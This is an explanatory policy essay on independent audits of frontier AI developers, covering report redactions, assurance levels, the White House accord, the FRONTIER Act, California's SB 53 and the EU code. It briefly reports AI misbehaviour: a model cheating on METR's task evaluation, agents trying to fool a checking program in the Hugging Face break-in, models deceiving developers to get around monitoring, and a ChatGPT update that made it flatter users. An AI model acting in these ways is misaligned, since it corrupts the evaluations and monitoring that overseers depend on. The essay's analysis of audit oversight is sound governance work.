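Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this material on the public's behalf and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The same facts can be both a trade secret and the best evidence about a risk. Suppose Larch's auditor writes that the assistant memorised patients' letters because the program for removing names had skipped 12,000 scanned documents from one hospital. Larch cuts the sentence because it reveals how the company prepares its training data. The published report still includes the finding that the assistant leaks letters, but other hospitals can't tell whether their own scanned documents are at risk, and experts can't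 judge whether the planned repair deals with the cause.

The same conflict led Anthropic to cut parts of METR's study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Competitors would like to know which uses of AI save the most time, but readers need much the same information to judge how soon the models might outpace the safety work.

METR attaches to its reports a statement of what the company could cut and what it did cut, and both have varied.

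| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR disclosed about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5, 2025 | Approve or reject the text | Three kinds of detail removed, with no effect on the conclusions |
| Study of four developers, early 2026 | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, without editing the report | Nothing important to the conclusions missing, except where noted |
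| Review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or cut any part | No cuts |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Cut non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Sato, who works at METR, listed what was cut from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. A reader can see from the list that these cuts probably matter little. The list for the research study, by contrast, shows that the published evidence is a poor guide to why METR reached its verdict. Without these lists, the two reports might have looked equally well supported.

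A good statement also discourages a developer from hiding bad news in the name of secrecy. For the research study, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. With that right in place, the developer can still remove a damaging fact, but it can't stop readers from learning that something important is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used a related safeguard, in which the reviewers read a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public never saw, so they could judge the company's actual argument.

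But the reader still has to trust the evaluator. METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to protect. Even an honest evaluator may misread the hidden evidence, and no outside expert can point out the mistake. The statement also comes from an organisation that needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access. METR's investigators acknowledged this pressure after OpenAI had made its own cuts to their report.

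A second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's interpretation of the evidence without making the evidence public. This would help with individual mistakes, but would do less to address Cotra's wider worry that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose grounds are hidden. Other developers and evaluators would learn that METR considered the risk low, but not what evidence had been enough to persuade it.

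## What laws, agreements and standards ask of an audit

A reader who can't see an auditor's evidence needs to know how much to rely on the conclusion. Accountants therefore state a level of assurance, usually "limited" or "reasonable". Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier, which cover only what an evaluator receives.

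### The four assurance levels

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor examines one system through an API, with access to several versions, the chain of thought and the word probabilities, and can switch the filters on or off. The company adds a few internal documents about that system and some written statements, which the auditor mostly accepts without checking. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. It would miss an ability that only skilled prompting reveals, and anything the company hides. At Larch, the auditor would accept without checking the company's statement that its test contained 2,000 requests. The auditor could conclude only that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence against Larch's claim.

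At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditor examines one or more systems and the company's wider practices. They have grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, and records of past incidents, and they interview people in several departments. They also rerun some of the company's tests and check that customers use the model that was tested. This auditor would probably find Larch's 300 missing requests and notice that the hospitals had a newer version. The auditor relies mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assumes that the parts they examined are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

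At AAL-3, the high-assurance level, everything the company does is in scope unless otherwise agreed. The auditors have white-box access to every model, can question anyone relevant, and follow training runs and releases as they happen. Someone other than the company pays for the audit. The auditors should catch most concealment, including a large secret training run, but they still assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

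At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several separately chosen teams inspect its buildings at short notice, take computer chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues take this approach from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety. The auditors could still miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

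| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible, after early pilots |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

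Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They admit that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, and they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 belongs at about AAL-1. It took four weeks from agreement on its questions to publication, covered only the agents' behaviour, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts. The investigators did more than AAL-1 requires by testing whether their records were complete, but they couldn't query the main model at all, which an AAL-1 auditor normally can. The level alone doesn't show these differences, so a reader also needs the list of what the auditor checked.

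### Why the auditor should examine the whole company

Auditors can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

- **The auditor examines the wrong system.** The auditor may see only the best-behaved model, and not the research versions or the internal tools with wider permissions.
- **The settings change.** If Larch lets its assistant send emails or relaxes a filter, the risk changes although the weights stay the same.
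- **Safe parts combine badly.** A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but answer it in harmless-looking pieces over several.
- **The security is in the wrong place.** A company may protect its public service well and its stored weights badly.

The case reports from inside developers support this argument. A test of the public product would not have shown that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors, and no test of GPT-4o could have shown that OpenAI had overruled its testers.

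Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and software, computing hardware, and governance. Records of how a company used its chips could reveal an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a document and what they stood to gain from it helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

Combining an audit's findings into one verdict is difficult because nobody has a standard method for weighing, for example, a good test result against a careless approval process. Brundage and colleagues call for research on such a method. Until one exists, a narrow audit that states its limits may be more useful than a broad one that rests on the auditor's general impression.

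### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion should lapse when the product changes. This requires the auditor to state exactly which product the conclusion covers. Larch's auditor might specify the model version, the filters and the databases that the assistant can search. If Larch added a database, the hospitals would know that the conclusion no longer covered the product.

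Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. The auditor can review things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, in occasional deep assessments. A new model or a serious accident should prompt a special review, and software can continuously monitor a product's settings or behaviour for changes.

The auditor has to decide in advance which changes invalidate an audit, because if every small change did, a product that its developer updates weekly would rarely have a valid one. This decision is partly guesswork, since changes that look small sometimes have large effects, as with the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

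### What the developers propose

The developers' own proposals share many of Brundage and colleagues' requirements for a sound test. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to check a developer's work: repeat the test, review its design, or review the whole argument from the results to the decision. It acknowledges that reviewing the design can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran the test. It also expects the argument to state the conditions under which a safety claim holds, which is the first step towards conclusions that expire.

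OpenAI's playbook, which is more technical, recommends that every report state which claim the test was meant to support, because the right setup depends on the claim. An important part of the setup is the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, memory and further attempts. An evaluator comparing two models should test both under the same conditions, but to find the most that a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest harness that a capable user could build.

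Two of OpenAI's examples show how much a test's setup can affect its results. When the UK AI Security Institute let models write ten times as much text during hacking exercises, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit, so the score was only a lower bound on the models' ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after it discounted the runs in which the model had cheated.

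The Forum's report and OpenAI's playbook both leave the company in charge. The Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate", at the times and depths that developers consider most informative, and excludes wider audits and regulatory compliance from its report. OpenAI's playbook covers evaluations of models, but it doesn't set rules for who chooses the evaluator or what the company must do about a bad result, and it leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. A developer could follow both documents in full without letting an outsider examine any of its decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, widen the scope when they find something, and work under standard terms so that a company can't pick a firm for its leniency.

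### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement on AI safety. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the agreement has four layers.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
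2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

This is close to the "three lines" model of corporate governance, with an outsider added. It would let an auditor report bad news to the board without going through the executives, which most developers' frameworks did not provide for in 2025. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

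The accord originally had no dates. Stan reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing their work, so the committee may meet before it has any findings from them.

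Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points to a larger gap. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells this kind of assurance, so Desai would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A company could keep its promise either by giving a team a year and access to its internal models or by paying for a week's review of a single filter.

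### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, would require outside audits. Members of both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In early September, it was listed as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

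The bill contains two kinds of audit. The first is a yearly check of whether a developer followed its own safety framework. It applies to companies that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and the lead auditor must sign the findings.

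The second kind applies to companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. Each company must hire a government-licensed organisation to judge continuously whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The assessment also covers models that only employees use. The bill sets deadlines for what follows the assessment.

1. At least every six months, the licensed organisation sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
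2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven more days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the main findings and that opinion. It also publishes a summary and a copy of the report with any cuts explained.

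These rules address several faults in today's arrangements. A developer couldn't keep a completed report from the government, and officials could challenge cuts that seemed too broad. Most of the serious outside findings in the Belfer Center's survey received no specific public response, but under these rules failing to respond would be illegal. Fines run up to $1 million a day for each violation. If the organisation learns that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must report this within seven days, much as Brundage and colleagues propose. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

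Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is weak because competent auditors could disagree enormously about both. An auditor who expects AI to cure many diseases could approve a model with a real chance of killing thousands of people. Regulations might narrow the standard, but the bill lets each organisation propose its own tests and measures when it applies for a licence.

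Developers would also choose their own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Licensing should exclude the worst firms, but a developer could look for the most lenient of the rest. The bill partly addresses this by letting the government order a further assessment at any time to reproduce the findings. But occasional checks at an official's discretion would probably have less effect than Gujarat's routine repeat measurements.

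### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the most advanced state law in force so far and requires much less outside involvement. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and reports on new models must state how much outsiders were involved. The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

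Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

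This definition wouldn't require a developer to report the theft of an advanced model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody either, so the duty to report it would have depended on whether the agents' attempts to fool a checking program fell into the deception category. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report any unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days. These reporting rules also affect audits, because a special review after an accident can happen only if someone outside the company hears about the accident.

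The federal bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The clause is aimed at California's law and similar ones in New York and Illinois. One national rule would spare developers a different audit in each state, but if that rule proved weak, no state could make up for it. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Senate leaders to require independent audits without eliminating strong state laws.

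The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models offers companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. For the most serious risks, companies that sign the code promise independent outside evaluations as well as their own tests. A company may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already passed the process, or if the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

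The code has a wider scope than the California and New York laws. Brundage and colleagues judge that it fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as addiction to AI. They judge that the state laws fully cover only information security and leave out social harms. But under the code, outsiders mainly test models, and there is no equivalent of the yearly audit that the Digital Services Act requires of large platforms.

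The table compares these rules. Its column on the FRONTIER Act describes the licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Law | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| Selection | Company hires the auditor | Company chooses a licensed organisation | No auditor required | Company chooses a qualified evaluator, with exceptions |
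| Payment | No reported rule | Regulations to cover funding and conflicts of interest | No rule | No separate fund |
| Access | No reported rule | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | No rule | 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations |
| Scope | Whether the company's controls work | Whether safeguards are adequate, including for internal models | The company decides | Tests of models for serious risks |
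| Publication | No reported rule | Summary and redacted report | Company's own reports mention outside involvement | Company reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes summaries if necessary |
| Duty to respond | Company fixes problems, and a board committee oversees this | Written reply within 14 days | None to an audit | Company considers the results when it decides whether the risk is acceptable |
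| Oversight of auditors | None reported | Government grants and revokes licences | None | No licensing of evaluators |

### Who would check the auditors

Only the FRONTIER Act includes a system for overseeing auditors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license them and would have to revoke an organisation's licence if, for example, it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In that last case, the organisation could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make, which gives auditors a reason to report problems in writing.

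Brundage and colleagues would give the job to a non-profit body like the one that inspects American accountancy firms. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want accreditation to have separate grades and specialities, so that a firm qualified to test for biological risks wouldn't automatically qualify to audit a company's governance. A non-profit could probably update its standards faster than a government department and would be somewhat further from politicians. The Under Secretary, by contrast, would be a political appointee in the same department as the US testing centre that the White House has reportedly drawn closer to itself.

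The two proposals also differ on lawsuits. Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would accept work that could bankrupt them. But the bill's protection would also cover careless auditors, whose main penalty would be losing their licence. Brundage and colleagues favour narrower protection that applies only if an auditor follows established good practice.

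### Objections to compulsory audits

An AAL-2 audit may cost $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. This is a small expense for the largest developers. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years averages $3.3 billion a year, so a $5 million annual audit would add about 0.15%. Employees' time and any delay to a release might cost more than the audit fee. Smaller companies have a stronger objection, since Desai warns that they may be unable to afford demanding audits. The bill's thresholds exempt many of them, though a small company's model can still be dangerous.

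Only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation in early 2026, so a sudden legal duty to hire auditors could bring in unqualified firms or lead auditors to recruit from the developers they are meant to check. The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage by starting the duty to hire a licensed organisation no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first one able to take a client. It would also let these organisations subcontract specialist work. The EU code excuses companies that can't find an evaluator, which is practical but leaves some models without an outside check. The accord's six companies all promised to hire an auditor by the same day, less than a month after they announced the deadline.

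**Security.** Every auditor with access to a developer's secrets is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. To limit this risk in the yearly compliance audit, the bill lets the company require auditors to read material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Such rules also make mistakes harder to catch, because the auditor can't recheck a document later. Restrictions on the licensed organisations must be narrowly tailored, and the report must describe any that materially limited the work, so readers can lower their confidence accordingly.

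An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will pass a company that promised very little. New York's audits of hiring software showed that a company can meet every formal requirement and still tell the public almost nothing. To prevent this, the bill would let the government set minimum requirements for frameworks and have the licensed organisations judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

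The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would rely on methods nobody has yet developed. This objection is strongest for questions such as whether a model would try to escape human control. It is much weaker for questions such as whether the filters were running, whether the tested version was the one released, and who approved the release. Auditors could check these now while researchers develop methods for the rest, provided that nobody treats passing these checks as proof that the model is safe overall.

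An applicant for a licence under the FRONTIER Act must submit its methods to the government, but a written plan shows little about how many faults the applicant would find. The government could test this by having applicants audit models with planted faults.
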